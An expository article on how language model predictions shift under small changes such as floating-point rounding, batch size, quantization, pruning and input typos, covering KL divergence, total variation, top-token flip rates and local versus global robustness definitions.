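# Robustness of language model predictions to small changes in weights and inputs

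## What a language model predicts and what can disturb it

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Chatbots write whole answers by repeatedly picking a continuation, adding it to the text and running the model again. The robustness of a model's predictions is the degree to which those probabilities stay the same when something changes slightly, such as a typo in the question or a rounding error in the arithmetic. Researchers call any such change a perturbation. Benign noise is a perturbation that nobody chose in order to cause harm. An adversarial perturbation is one that somebody found by searching among all changes up to a certain size for the one that does the most damage.

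The result of comparing two language models may change on a different machine. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the same competition mathematics problems under twelve combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size (the number of requests the hardware handles together). In a common 16-bit number format, the model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across these combinations. Companies that compress a model to run it cheaply also worry whether the smaller copy still gives the same answers, and anyone defending a model against attack needs to know how much harm a small deliberate change can do.

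### From text to probabilities

The model works on tokens rather than words. A token is a common word, part of a word or a single character, and a vocabulary typically has 50,000 or more tokens. For example, "unhappiness" might split into "un", "happi" and "ness" (Breeden, 2026, *The Simple Mathematics of Large Language Models*). The model first replaces each token with its embedding, a list (or vector) of perhaps a few thousand numbers. Tokens with similar uses end up with similar vectors.

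These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer uses information from the surrounding text to compute an update to each vector, then adds it to that vector, so "bank" gets a different vector after "river" than after "money". The weights are the numbers that determine how these updates are computed. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same from one prompt to the next. The intermediate vectors, called activations or hidden states, are computed anew for each prompt.

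At the top of the stack one vector, h, stands for everything the model has extracted from the text so far. The model multiplies it by a large table of weights, W, which has one row per token in the vocabulary. Out comes one raw score per token, the logit. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, write this last stage as

z = Wh,  oᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where z is the list of logits and o the list of probabilities. The second formula is softmax. It makes every score positive and divides by the total, so that the probabilities add up to one.

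In an invented example with a three-token vocabulary, a model reads "The cat sat on the" and assigns logits of 3 to "mat", 2 to "floor" and −2 to "purple". Softmax converts these to probabilities of 72.7%, 26.8% and 0.49%. The margin is the gap between the two highest logits, here 1. Raising the logit of "floor" by 0.1 increases its probability from 26.8% to 28.8%, while the same change to the logit of "purple" increases its probability from 0.49% to 0.54%, an increase about forty times smaller.

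Real models show the same pattern. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran each prompt 50 times on four open models while varying the other prompts that shared the chip, which changes the rounding slightly. The logits moved by similar amounts for likely and unlikely tokens, but the probabilities moved noticeably only when they were between roughly 0.1 and 0.9. Small changes should therefore alter answers mainly when two candidates have similar probabilities. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), a study of altered French inputs, found that the answers that went from right to wrong were mostly those whose top two options had been close in probability before the change.

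Liu and colleagues warn that a high probability does not guarantee stability. By their formula, if h changes by Δh, the logit gap between tokens a and b changes by (wₐ − w_b)·Δh, where wₐ and w_b are the two tokens' rows in W. Fu and colleagues' result describes how softmax responds to a given change in the logits, but the size of that change depends on W and the direction of Δh, neither of which can be determined from the probability alone.

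### Where a disturbance gets in

The most familiar disturbances are errors in the prompt. People mistype, and software that reads scanned pages confuses letters. *How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) corrupts encyclopedia text in six ways, with everyday causes such as these in mind. A one-letter error can affect a model more than it affects a human reader, because the misspelled word may break into different tokens, and more of them.

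Activations change for a less visible reason, which is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so in the usual 16-bit formats 1.00012 becomes 1.0, as Yuan and colleagues illustrate. Because sums are rounded too, the order of addition matters. On an ordinary computer, adding 10²⁰ to 0.1 and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article by Horace He at Thinking Machines, traces most of the variation users see to server load. A busy server handles more requests at once, and the software orders its additions differently for different batch sizes.

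The demonstration by He used a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model with randomness switched off, so that it always chose the most probable token. A thousand identical requests to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" produced 80 different texts. All thousand were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and each text continued from its own wording. When the software kept the order of additions fixed, all thousand texts were identical. Yuan and colleagues measured the probabilities at another such split: in one run "know" had 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while in another "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%.

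The most common way to edit a model's weights is quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits. Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, simulated a simple version. They divided the weights into groups of, say, 128, placed evenly spaced levels between the smallest and largest weight in each group, and moved every weight to the nearest level. Eight bits allow 256 levels, so no weight moves by more than 1/510 of its group's range, apart from some further rounding in storage. Four bits allow only 16 levels, which raises the limit to 1/30. On 8,398 multiple-choice questions, the 8-bit copy of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, changed 5.0% of the original's answers. The 4-bit copy answered 50.6% of the questions differently from the 8-bit copy.

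Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Breach in the Shield*, sort disturbances into external ones, which reach the model through its input, and internal ones, which alter its weights. They add model merging, which blends two models' weights into one, as a second routine cause of internal disturbances. The entry points are connected, since a reworded prompt changes the embeddings and, through them, every later activation. But a large change at an intermediate layer doesn't always change the output. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) describes pairs of rewrites that both change the hidden states a lot, though only one of them alters the answer.

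### The choices behind a measurement

To put a number on robustness, a researcher has to settle what to perturb and by how much, whether to pick the perturbation at random or search for a bad one, and how to score the shift in the output. Results that look contradictory often differ in one of these. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models*, set them out compactly for a prompt x:

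- allowed changes: all x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε
- average-case shift: the expected value of D(p(·|x) ‖ p(·|x′)), with x′ drawn at random from the allowed changes
- worst-case shift: the largest value of D(p(·|x) ‖ p(·|x′)) over all allowed changes

Here d is a distance between prompts, ε is the limit on that distance, and p(·|x) is the model's output probabilities given x. D is any score of how much two sets of probabilities differ. KL divergence and total variation are common choices, and many studies count how often the top answer changes. All of this describes local robustness because it concerns a single x. A claim of global robustness would have to cover every input or a whole distribution of inputs.

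Chan and colleagues partly tested the gap between random and searched-for changes. They picked token positions at random and used the model's gradients (the rates at which its error changes as the input changes) to shortlist 50 replacement tokens for each position. They tried each replacement and kept the most damaging. As a control, they put a random token in the same position. The chosen tokens disrupted the output more than the random ones in all six models they tested, although the number and position of the edits were the same. This is still not a true worst case, because they searched only over replacements and picked the positions at random.

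Average and worst-case sensitivity are easy to confuse. Hiremath and Hiremath define their sensitivity score as an average, because sampling makes it computable, and then derive a limit on worst-case risk by replacing the maximum with this average. The replacement is invalid because a limit that holds with the maximum can fail with the average, which is never larger, as they note when defining the score. If one change in a thousand shifts the output by 1 and the rest do nothing, the average shift is 0.001 and the largest is 1.

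The choice of score can also reverse a conclusion. When Chan and colleagues replaced 30% of the characters in GPT-2's input with random ones, the text it generated differed from the original by 0.883 on a scale from 0 to 1. At 50%, the difference rose to 0.932. But the negative log-likelihood, which is higher when the model assigns the text a lower probability, fell from 7.21 to 6.73, so by that score the heavier corruption did less harm. This may be partly because garbled words split into different tokens, which changes the units that the negative log-likelihood averages over.

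### What counts as small

A norm is a rule for turning a list of changes into a single size. In a model with two weights, one edit might change the weights by 3 and 4, and another by 5 and 0. The Euclidean norm, which is ordinary straight-line distance, gives both edits a size of 5, since √(3² + 4²) = √(5² + 0²) = 5. The first edit is smaller if size means the largest single change (4 versus 5), but the second is smaller if size means the number of weights changed (1 versus 2).

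A change to a model's weights can be called small because no weight moves far, as in quantization, or because almost none moves at all, as when a handful of weights are deleted. The distinction matters little with two weights, but Qwen3-0.6B has about 440 million in the parts that Khan and T rounded. If every one of them moves by a tiny amount δ, the Euclidean norm of the whole change is √440,000,000 × δ, or roughly 21,000 δ. A single weight would have to move by 21,000 δ to produce a change with the same norm.

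Under any of these rules, the size of a change does not determine how much damage it does. Dai and colleagues set weights of a Qwen2.5 model to zero and tested it on geography questions. Removing a random 5% of the weights made little difference, but removing 1% chosen with their own sensitivity score reduced accuracy to below chance.

The natural measure of a prompt perturbation's size is the number of edited tokens, but this doesn't distinguish edits that change the meaning from edits that don't. Deleting "not" from a question and swapping "big" for "large" are each one edit, but deleting "not" probably changes the correct answer, and a good model should change its answer too. Hiremath and Hiremath therefore reserve the label "semantics-preserving" for perturbations that leave the intended meaning roughly unchanged. Weight perturbations don't have this problem because they leave the question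 the same.

### Stability and correctness

A model that answered "A" to every multiple-choice question would be perfectly stable but wrong on most questions. In a less extreme case, the 8-bit copy of Qwen3-0.6B got 50.5% of Khan and T's questions wrong, but only 5.0% of its answers differed from the original model's, so both versions gave the same wrong answer on at least 45% of the questions. A test of stability under rounding would not count these as failures.

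Similar cases occur when questions are reworded. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on paraphrased questions. On SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.0% with the original wording and 0.0% averaged over the paraphrases. Its accuracy stayed the same, but we can't tell from the score whether it repeated one wrong answer or gave a new one each time.

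Accuracy can also change little while the grades of many individual answers change. GPT-3.5's score on the same test fell by only 2.3 points when Faghih and colleagues replaced its original answers with the majority result across wordings, but the grade (correct, incorrect or not attempted) changed for 21.8% of the questions. Only 9.1% of the original answers and 6.8% of the majority answers were correct, so some of those changes must have been between incorrect and not attempted.

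## Measuring how far the output moved

A model's test score changes only when an answer switches between right and wrong. To detect smaller changes, researchers measure how much the model's output probabilities shift.

### Four scores on one example

Suppose a model assigns its four vocabulary tokens the logits 2.0, 1.5, 0 and −1, and a perturbation raises the second logit by 0.6.

| Token | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
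|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 55.8% | 2.0 | 43.7% |
| B | 1.5 | 33.9% | 2.1 | 48.3% |
| C | 0 | 7.6% | 0 | 5.9% |
| D | −1 | 2.8% | −1 | 2.2% |

The margin was 0.5 in favour of A. The perturbation shifted it by 0.6 towards B, so B now leads by 0.1 and the top answer has flipped. The flip rate is the share of positions in a text, or of questions in a test, where this happens.

Two other scores use all the probabilities. With p for the original ones and q for the perturbed ones, they are

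TV = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

KL = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Total variation (TV) is the amount of probability that moved from some outcomes to others. Here B gained the 0.144 that A, C and D together lost, and the ½ in the formula avoids counting that transfer twice. TV ranges from 0 to 1. KL divergence averages the log-ratio of old to new probability, weighted by the old probabilities. The four terms are 0.137, −0.120, 0.019 and 0.007, which sum to about 0.042 nats (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms). KL has no upper limit, and it depends on the order of the two distributions, so swapping p and q gives 0.044.

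Neither score determines whether a given position flips. If the perturbation had raised A by 0.6 instead of B, total variation would have been 0.139 and KL 0.043, almost the same as before, but A would have remained the top token by a larger margin. The link between these scores and flips appears only over many positions. All of these measures require access to the probabilities, so for a chatbot that shows only its text, researchers have to use statistical tests of sampled answers.

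### Why flips follow the square root of KL

Write Δᵢ for the change in logit i, and E[·] for an average weighted by the original probabilities. Putting the softmax formula into the definition of KL gives, exactly,

KL = log E[e^Δ] − E[Δ]

For small changes, log E[e^Δ] is approximately E[Δ] + ½ Var(Δ), where Var is the variance under the same weights. The two E[Δ] terms cancel and leave

KL ≈ ½ Var(Δ)

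A variance grows with the square of the changes. In the example the formula gives ½ × 0.6² × 0.339 × 0.661 = 0.040, close to the exact 0.042. (For a change in the weights, the Fisher matrix does the job that the variance does here.)

The margin and total variation have no such cancellation. The gap between A and B changes by exactly Δ_A − Δ_B, and each probability changes by roughly pᵢ(Δᵢ − E[Δ]), so both grow in proportion to Δ. Smaller versions of the same perturbation show the difference:

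| Rise in B's logit | A's lead over B | Total variation | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.014 | 0.0004 |
| 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.070 | 0.010 |
| 0.6 | −0.10 | 0.144 | 0.042 |

A tenfold larger change multiplies total variation by about 10 and KL by more than 100.

Each position in a text has its own margin, and its prediction flips when the perturbation moves the runner-up forward by more than that margin. A perturbation that typically shifts margins by 0.1 puts only positions with margins of about 0.1 or less at risk. If margins are spread evenly near zero, the flip rate is roughly ½ρ times the average size of the shift, where ρ is the share of positions per unit of margin close to zero. The ½ appears because only about half of the shifts favour the runner-up. The flip rate therefore grows in proportion to the size of the change, while KL grows with its square. This makes the flip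 rate proportional to the square root of KL, so cutting KL to a quarter should only halve the flip rate.

### Flips behind a steady accuracy

Interest in flips came from work on compression, where engineers usually judged a compressed model by its benchmark accuracy. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared 16-bit chat models from the Llama 2 and Yi families with quantized copies on seven benchmarks. Accuracy changed by no more than about 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Unlike the flip rate defined above, this count omits changes from one wrong answer to another. Including them would have raised the multiple-choice figures by a further 20–40%.

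The gains and losses roughly balance because the models were less confident in their wrong answers, so those answers changed more often. This offsets the fact that, on a question with four options, a right answer can go wrong in three ways but a wrong one can become right in only one. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the probability gap between the two best options averaged 0.758 when Llama2-70b was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. One 4-bit copy changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones. Somewhat more than a third of the changed wrong answers can be expected to become correct, which is enough to make the gains and losses roughly equal.

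Perplexity, a standard score based on the average log-probability of the correct next token, can hide changes in the same way, because a rise in one token's probability can cancel a fall in another's. Dutta and colleagues therefore recommended reporting KL and flips as well. The two measures ranked compressed models almost identically on MMLU, with a rank correlation of 0.981, but that correlation can't be used to calculate how many answers will change at a given KL, such as 0.05.

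### 802 copies of 19 models

*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) studies that conversion in 802 altered copies of 19 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The alterations came from nine families. One rounded each weight to the nearest level, and two (GPTQ and AWQ) used sample text to guide the rounding. Three set weights to zero: magnitude pruning, Wanda and SparseGPT. The other three rounded the stored activations of earlier tokens, deleted whole layers, or added Gaussian noise to the weights.

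If the original model and the copy each wrote their own text, their texts would soon diverge, leaving no matching positions to compare. Felicio used teacher forcing to avoid this. Both models read the same text, which was either an answer written by the original or an existing text, and Felicio compared their next-token predictions at every position. Felicio then averaged KL, total variation and flips over these positions.

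The share of positions where the top token changed, or flipped, was nearly equal to the total variation. The median was 1.05 flips per unit of total variation, and 95% of the copies lay between 0.89 and 1.29. At a total variation of 0.02, the top token therefore changes at about 2% of positions, whichever family of compression was used.

For any one model on any one body of text, the share of tokens that flipped was closely proportional to the square root of the KL. But the constant of proportionality ranged from 0.130 to 0.565 across 54 combinations of model and text, so a KL of 0.01 could mean that anywhere from 1.3% to 5.7% of tokens flip.

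Most of this spread comes from averaging KL over positions before taking the root. For example, two texts of 100 tokens can both have an average KL of 0.01 if every position in the first has a KL of 0.01, while one position in the second has a KL of 1 and the rest have a KL of 0. The first text may contain several flips, but the second can contain at most one. Encyclopedia prose is closer to the first text. Grade-school mathematics is closer to the second, because most of its tokens are nearly certain and a few account for most of the divergence.

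Comparing KL values from different reports can give the wrong ranking. Felicio took all pairs of copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10% and checked whether the copy with the smaller KL had fewer flips. For the same model and text, KL ordered 0.2% of pairs wrongly, which fits the near-perfect ranking that Dutta and colleagues saw within one benchmark. Across models and texts, the error rate was 10.8%, against 1.3% for total variation. The square root also makes improvements look larger in KL than in flips. In Gemma 3 models trained with 4-bit rounding in mind, KL was 0.29 to 0.57 times its value under ordinary rounding, while flips were 0.55 to 0.77 times theirs.

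No theorem guarantees that the ratio will be near one. Felicio proves that a flip needs a total variation of at least half the probability gap between the top two tokens. In the four-token example the gap was 0.220, so a flip needed at least 0.110, and the perturbation produced 0.144. Summing this bound over a text gives a ceiling on the flip rate, and the compressed models reached a median of 16% of that ceiling. A simulation that added undirected random noise to the original models' logits reproduced the measured ratios with a median error of about 3%, so the ratio seems to depend on how models spread their probabilities and on compression pushing logits in no particular direction. A perturbation deliberately aimed at near-ties would satisfy neither condition, and the ceiling allows about six times as many flips at the same total variation.

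### Where the conversion failed

Because the analysis grew as results came in, Felicio registered predictions before running two further tests. One used a new kind of text, Python programs written by eight of the same models. The ratio of flips to total variation stayed between 0.98 and 1.05 for all eight, and the square-root exponent also stayed in its registered range. The prediction that all families share one KL curve to within 5.5% failed for every model, though only 38% of the original combinations would have met this strict criterion. A formula for predicting the KL constant was off by more than its tolerance for five of the eight models.

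The other test used three models from outside the study and included compressed versions running on real low-precision software, whereas the main study had mostly simulated the rounding. The ratio of flips to total variation fell inside the expected band for 37 of the 38 real compressed versions. On code, its median fell below the registered floor of 0.99 for Mistral-Nemo (0.91) and Granite (0.987). When Felicio used one kind of text to predict flips on another, the median errors were 9.5–15.6% with total variation and 34–53% with KL. Mistral-Nemo also exceeded the registered limit of 10% for total variation. Ten of the 12 runs with an 8-bit floating-point format crashed, so that format remains untested.

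The square-root relation holds up to a KL of about 0.25 nats, which covers most 4-bit models, but breaks down under very heavy compression. At 2 bits per weight, 94–100% of top tokens change, so the flip rate can rise little or no further.

Total variation is useful in speculative decoding, a way of speeding up a large model. A small model drafts several tokens and the large one accepts those consistent with its own predictions, so each flip slows generation. In tests with real serving software, total variation measured under teacher forcing predicted the acceptance rate with average errors of 1.1–2.4%. Predictions from KL were off by 2.5–5.1% on mathematics and about 18–22% on code.

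A flip rate still doesn't measure how the flips affect accuracy. Felicio compared two pruned copies of Gemma-3-4B with the same KL on mathematics problems and nearly the same flip rate. One lost 33.3 points of accuracy and the other gained 4.8.

### The floor under every measurement

All these scores compare two runs, and rounding can make even two runs of an unaltered model differ. Rounding is deterministic. When Thinking Machines multiplied the same two matrices on the same chip a thousand times, every result was identical to the last bit. Results differ when the order of the additions changes, most often because the batch size has changed, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). A larger batch doesn't necessarily have a larger effect. In an example from *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B answered one prompt alone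 and in several batches, always choosing the most likely token. Its answer in a batch of 8 diverged from the answer it gave alone at token 58, but its answers in batches of 32 and 128 didn't diverge.

The number format sets the size of the rounding. After the leading binary digit, the common 16-bit formats BF16 and FP16 store 7 and 10 digits, and the 32-bit format FP32 stores 23. Each extra digit halves the spacing between neighbouring numbers, so BF16 should be 2³ = 8 times coarser than FP16, and FP16 2¹³ = 8,192 times coarser than FP32. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, found exactly these ratios in the smallest margin shifts they could detect. They ran Qwen2.5-0.5B on texts one at a time and then in batches of 32, and compared the top token at 32,640 positions. Repeating the one-at-a-time run changed nothing, but batching changed the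 top token at 320 positions in BF16, 45 in FP16 and none in FP32.

These counts fit the argument that flips grow in proportion to the shift. An eighth of 320 is 40, close to the 45 observed. The typical shift in FP32 was about 870 times smaller than in FP16, so the expected number of flips is 0.05, and observing none is no evidence that FP32 is immune. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, make the same point using 2.6 million positions. The median margin was between 4 and 19, depending on the model, but about 1% of positions had margins below 0.1 and about 1 in 10,000 had margins below 0.001. Moving from one type of chip to another shifted the margin by a median of 0.063 in BF16 and by a few hundred-thousandths with FP32 arithmetic. Since the number of near-ties shrinks in proportion to the threshold,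 making the arithmetic ten times more precise reduces flips by a factor of ten, and only exact arithmetic would eliminate them.

*MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) measured batch effects on five models and three benchmarks. Between 0.3% and 1.3% of tokens changed, and for four of the models the replacement was always among the top three candidates. The fifth, a distilled reasoning model, sometimes switched to a much lower-ranked token.

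| Study | What changed between runs | What the percentages count | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | batch size | tokens that flip | 0.3–1.3% | – | – |
| Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty | batch of 1 or 32 | tokens that flip | 0.98% | 0.14% | 0% |
| Yuan and colleagues | chip type, chip count, batch size | answers that diverge | over 90% | – | 2.2% |
| Cooper and colleagues | chip type | answers that diverge | 31–100% | – | 0–0.51% |

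(The FP32 figure from Cooper and colleagues is for weights stored in 16 bits and arithmetic done in 32.)

This floor is high enough to matter for light compression. In Felicio's data, rounding weights to 8 bits produced a median KL of about 0.0009, whose square root is 0.03. With the measured range of constants, this corresponds to flips at roughly 0.4–1.7% of positions, about what Chu and colleagues saw from batching alone. If an 8-bit copy and the original are tested at different batch sizes, the measured difference could come mostly from the batch size. BF16 also creates exact ties, because its logits can only take values about 0.06 to 0.25 apart. Felicio found such ties at a median of 1.16% of positions and computed the logits in FP32 for every analysis that involved margins.

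A measurement can also miss the noise floor. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that with texts of 384 tokens, batches of 8 or 16 shifted the margin at about 54% of positions, and batches of 32 shifted it at none. With texts of 512 tokens, no batch size had any effect, so a tester who used only that length would have concluded that the model was perfectly repeatable. Cooper and colleagues ran into the opposite error because the standard prompt template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date. When their runs spanned two calendar days, up to 37.6% of prompts appeared to diverge between chips, although the hardware had caused none of the differences.

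### How one flip spreads

A token flip rate around 1% can accompany a divergence rate near 100%, because everything the model writes after a flip builds on the changed token. On one mathematics benchmark, 0.48% of Llama-3.1-8B's tokens flipped. If each token had that chance of flipping independently, half of all answers would diverge within about 145 tokens, and reasoning models write thousands of tokens per answer.

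Chu and colleagues counted flips only up to the first one in each answer, because later mismatches come from different text and carry no information about rounding. In their traces, small errors also didn't build up before the first flip. In Llama-3.1-8B, the stored activations differed from those of a reference run by a small, steady amount until the first flip, and then the difference jumped about 40-fold.

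Switching between the two 16-bit formats can be enough to change a model's answer. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran the same prompts in BF16 and FP16 on the same chip, and 49–100% of the answers differed, depending on model and task. With TinyLlama, 59 of 100 mathematics answers diverged, and 24 of those differed in length, one by 236 tokens. Rounding error inside the network was about as large for the answers that stayed the same. The diverging answers had a smaller margin between the top two tokens at the point where they split, and in 30 of the 59, BF16 had produced an exact tie.

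How much this matters depends on the task. Of 100 mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-3B solved 9 only in BF16 and 10 only in FP16, so 19% of the grades changed, although accuracy was 27% in BF16 and 28% in FP16. On coding problems, the same model's programs matched token for token 26.2% of the time but got the same test result 97.6% of the time. Long reasoning is more sensitive. For the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model whose accuracy varied so much in BF16, Yuan and colleagues found that the length of an answer to a competition problem had a standard deviation across hardware settings of about 9,200 tokens in BF16 and about 6,000 in FP16. In FP32, both length and accuracy stayed constant.

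### Partial remedies

Running everything in FP32 roughly doubles memory use and computing time. Yuan and colleagues' method, LayerCast, stores weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 just before each multiplication. It keeps divergence below 3.4% and uses 34% less memory than full FP32. Cooper and colleagues fixed the order of additions in the network's large matrix multiplications, which then produced identical bits on three generations of chips. Across twelve combinations of model and benchmark, one problem still diverged because they had not fixed the order in another part of the network. LMSYS has added similar fixed-order routines to its serving software, which make results independent of batch size.

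Since flips occur at small margins, another option is to do the extra computation only there. Chu and colleagues' system recalculates a token in a repeatable way whenever its margin falls below a threshold. Checking 15–19% of tokens made two models' answers fully repeatable, but the distilled reasoning model needed checks on 49.5% because it had many near-ties. Du and colleagues recalculated only the final multiplication, which produces the logits. This raised agreement between BF16 and FP16 on TinyLlama's mathematics answers from 41% to 63% and added less than 4% to the running time. The benefit vanished at batch sizes of 8 or more, because the two runs then fed different activations into that last step.

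Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried to remove the near-ties instead, by training a small model to produce larger margins. The share of answers that changed with batch size fell from 53.8% to 38.1%, but accuracy also fell, from 35.9% to 33.1%. The remaining flips occurred at the same margins as before, because training does not change the rounding.

### When the KL function is wrong

Software can compute the KL incorrectly even when both sets of probabilities are available. The KL can never be negative, yet users of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, have reported negative values since 2019. The usual advice was to replace them with zero. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) shows that many positive results are wrong too.

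Rounding error distorts KL when two models are close because the positive and negative terms of its sum nearly cancel, which is also why KL is quadratic in small changes. When B's logit rises by only 0.06 in the four-token example, the positive terms add up to 0.01370 and the negative one is −0.01330, leaving 0.0004. Software that kept only three decimals would calculate 0.014 − 0.013 = 0.001, more than twice the true value. The closer the two models are, the larger the share of the result that is rounding error. Total variation should be less affected, because it shrinks only in proportion to the change.

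So the errors are largest for the models that compression changes least. Yang and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-1.5B with a nearly lossless 8-bit copy in FP16. PyTorch's standard function put the average KL 19% too low and returned negative values for 30% of tokens. They also compressed one layer at a time to find the most sensitive one, a common way to decide where to keep more precision, and the average KL came out negative for 24 of the 28 layers. For the rounding floor, which is the KL between two ways of running the same unaltered model that should give identical results, the reported value was off by more than 600% in both FP32 and FP16.

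Correcting the function alone didn't help much. Even with an exact function, the average KL for the 8-bit copy was 16.5% too high, because the probabilities had already been rounded before they were passed to the function. A second method calculated KL from the differences between the two models' logits instead of the probabilities, as a sum of terms that cannot be negative. It matched a high-precision reference at every token for every compressed copy tested.

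## Local and global robustness

The scores in the previous section measure how much the output changed for the prompts and perturbations that were tested. Calling a model robust also predicts its behavior on untested ones, so the claim has to specify which prompts and perturbations it covers.

### Around one input

Write F(x) for the model's top answer to a prompt x. As before, d(x, x′) is the distance between two prompts and ε is the largest distance allowed. The model is locally robust at x if

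F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε

Another version limits the shift in all the probabilities. Hiremath and Hiremath call a model robust at x if

D(p(·|x) ‖ p(·|x′)) ≤ δ for every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε

where D is a score such as total variation and δ is the largest shift allowed.

A model can meet either condition and fail the other, since total variation alone doesn't determine whether the top answer flips. However, Felicio's bound rules out a flip when total variation is at most δ and δ is less than half the gap between the top two probabilities.

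Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, recommended limiting the change in the scores, because this condition also makes sense for inputs close to the boundary between two answers. They tested a small network for aircraft collision avoidance at five arbitrary inputs. The network was robust at three of them when no label's score could change by 0.01 or more, at four when the limit was 0.02, and at all five when it was 0.03.

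Both conditions are worst-case, because a single bad x′ breaks them. Weaker conditions need a rule for drawing x′ at random, such as "replace one randomly chosen token". Average-case robustness limits the expected shift under that rule. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, defines probabilistic robustness as the probability that the answer stays the same:

PR(x) = Pr[F(x′) = F(x)]

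Robey, Chamon and colleagues proposed a measure that ignores a small share ρ of perturbations in *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022). Applied to output shifts, the measure is the smallest number that the shift exceeds with probability at most ρ.

Suppose a prompt has 1,000 equally likely edits. Of these, 900 shift the model's output distribution by a total variation distance of 0.01, 99 shift it by 0.1, and one shifts it by 0.8 and changes the answer.

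| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Average-case shift | 0.02 |
| Probabilistic robustness | 99.9% |
| Robey and colleagues' measure, ρ = 1% | 0.1 |
| Worst-case shift | 0.8 |
| Locally robust (same answer for every edit) | no |

Zhao argues that the probability of failure is the more practical quantity when perturbations are accidental, while the worst case matters for security. The choice also affects training. Robey and colleagues note that training on worst-case perturbations tends to lower accuracy on ordinary inputs, and that training on random ones leaves models too easy to fool. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, their compromise beat the alternatives by six percentage points on the measure it was designed for, robustness to 99% of perturbations.

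All of these definitions also apply to changes in the weights. The prompt then stays fixed, and the comparison is between the model's predictions with the trained weights and its predictions with altered ones.

### Why no useful model is stable everywhere

The simplest meaning of global robustness is local robustness at every input. No useful model has this property. Consider three questions, each one token away from the next:

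- Is ice colder than steam?
- Is steam colder than steam?
- Is steam colder than ice?

The correct answers are yes, no and no. A model whose answer never changed after a one-token edit would have to give the same answer to all three. Any text can be turned into any other by replacing, adding or deleting one token at a time, so the model would have to give the same answer to every text.

Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, prove that no classifier that gives more than one answer can be globally robust. With continuous inputs, they draw a straight line between two inputs that get different answers. The answer must change somewhere along the line, and around that point an arbitrarily small perturbation can change it. With discrete inputs, global robustness fails if a perturbation may change even one feature.

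They go on to conclude that any classifier declared locally robust is guaranteed not to be, which doesn't follow. One of their examples is a classifier that takes a single number as input and switches its answer from 0 to 1 at about 0.6946. At 0.7, its answer stays the same under every perturbation smaller than 0.0054, so it is locally robust there even though it isn't at 0.6946. Their proof does show that robustness at a few tested points doesn't imply robustness at all points.

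Total variation between output distributions obeys the triangle inequality, so the shift over a chain of edits is at most the sum of the shifts from each edit. (KL divergence does not obey it.) If no single edit to any text can shift the output distribution by more than δ in total variation, then k edits can shift it by at most kδ. A local bound that holds uniformly at every input therefore also guarantees global stability.

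The same inequality also sets a minimum for δ. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 95% for the first question above and 5% for the third, its output moves by at least 0.9 over two edits, so δ must be at least 0.45. "Is Paris in France?" and "Is Paris in Spain?" are only one edit apart, so δ must be at least 0.9 for a model equally sure of those answers, and a uniform bound that loose guarantees almost nothing.

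### Weaker global requirements

Researchers have relaxed the impossible requirement in several ways. Each version below must hold for every pair of inputs x and x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε.

| Version | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Same answer | F(x) = F(x′) |
| Bounded change | no answer's score changes by δ or more |
| Confidence threshold | F(x) = F(x′) if the margin at x is at least m |
| Abstention | F(x) = F(x′), or the model abstains on x or x′ |

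Katz and colleagues used the bounded-change version, which they had introduced in *Reluplex* (2017). It permits flips between nearly tied answers, so the chain argument doesn't rule it out. However, it doesn't directly guarantee any answer, and it is hard to check because neither of the two inputs is fixed. Their software could verify local robustness for networks with several hundred nodes, but global robustness only for networks with a few dozen.

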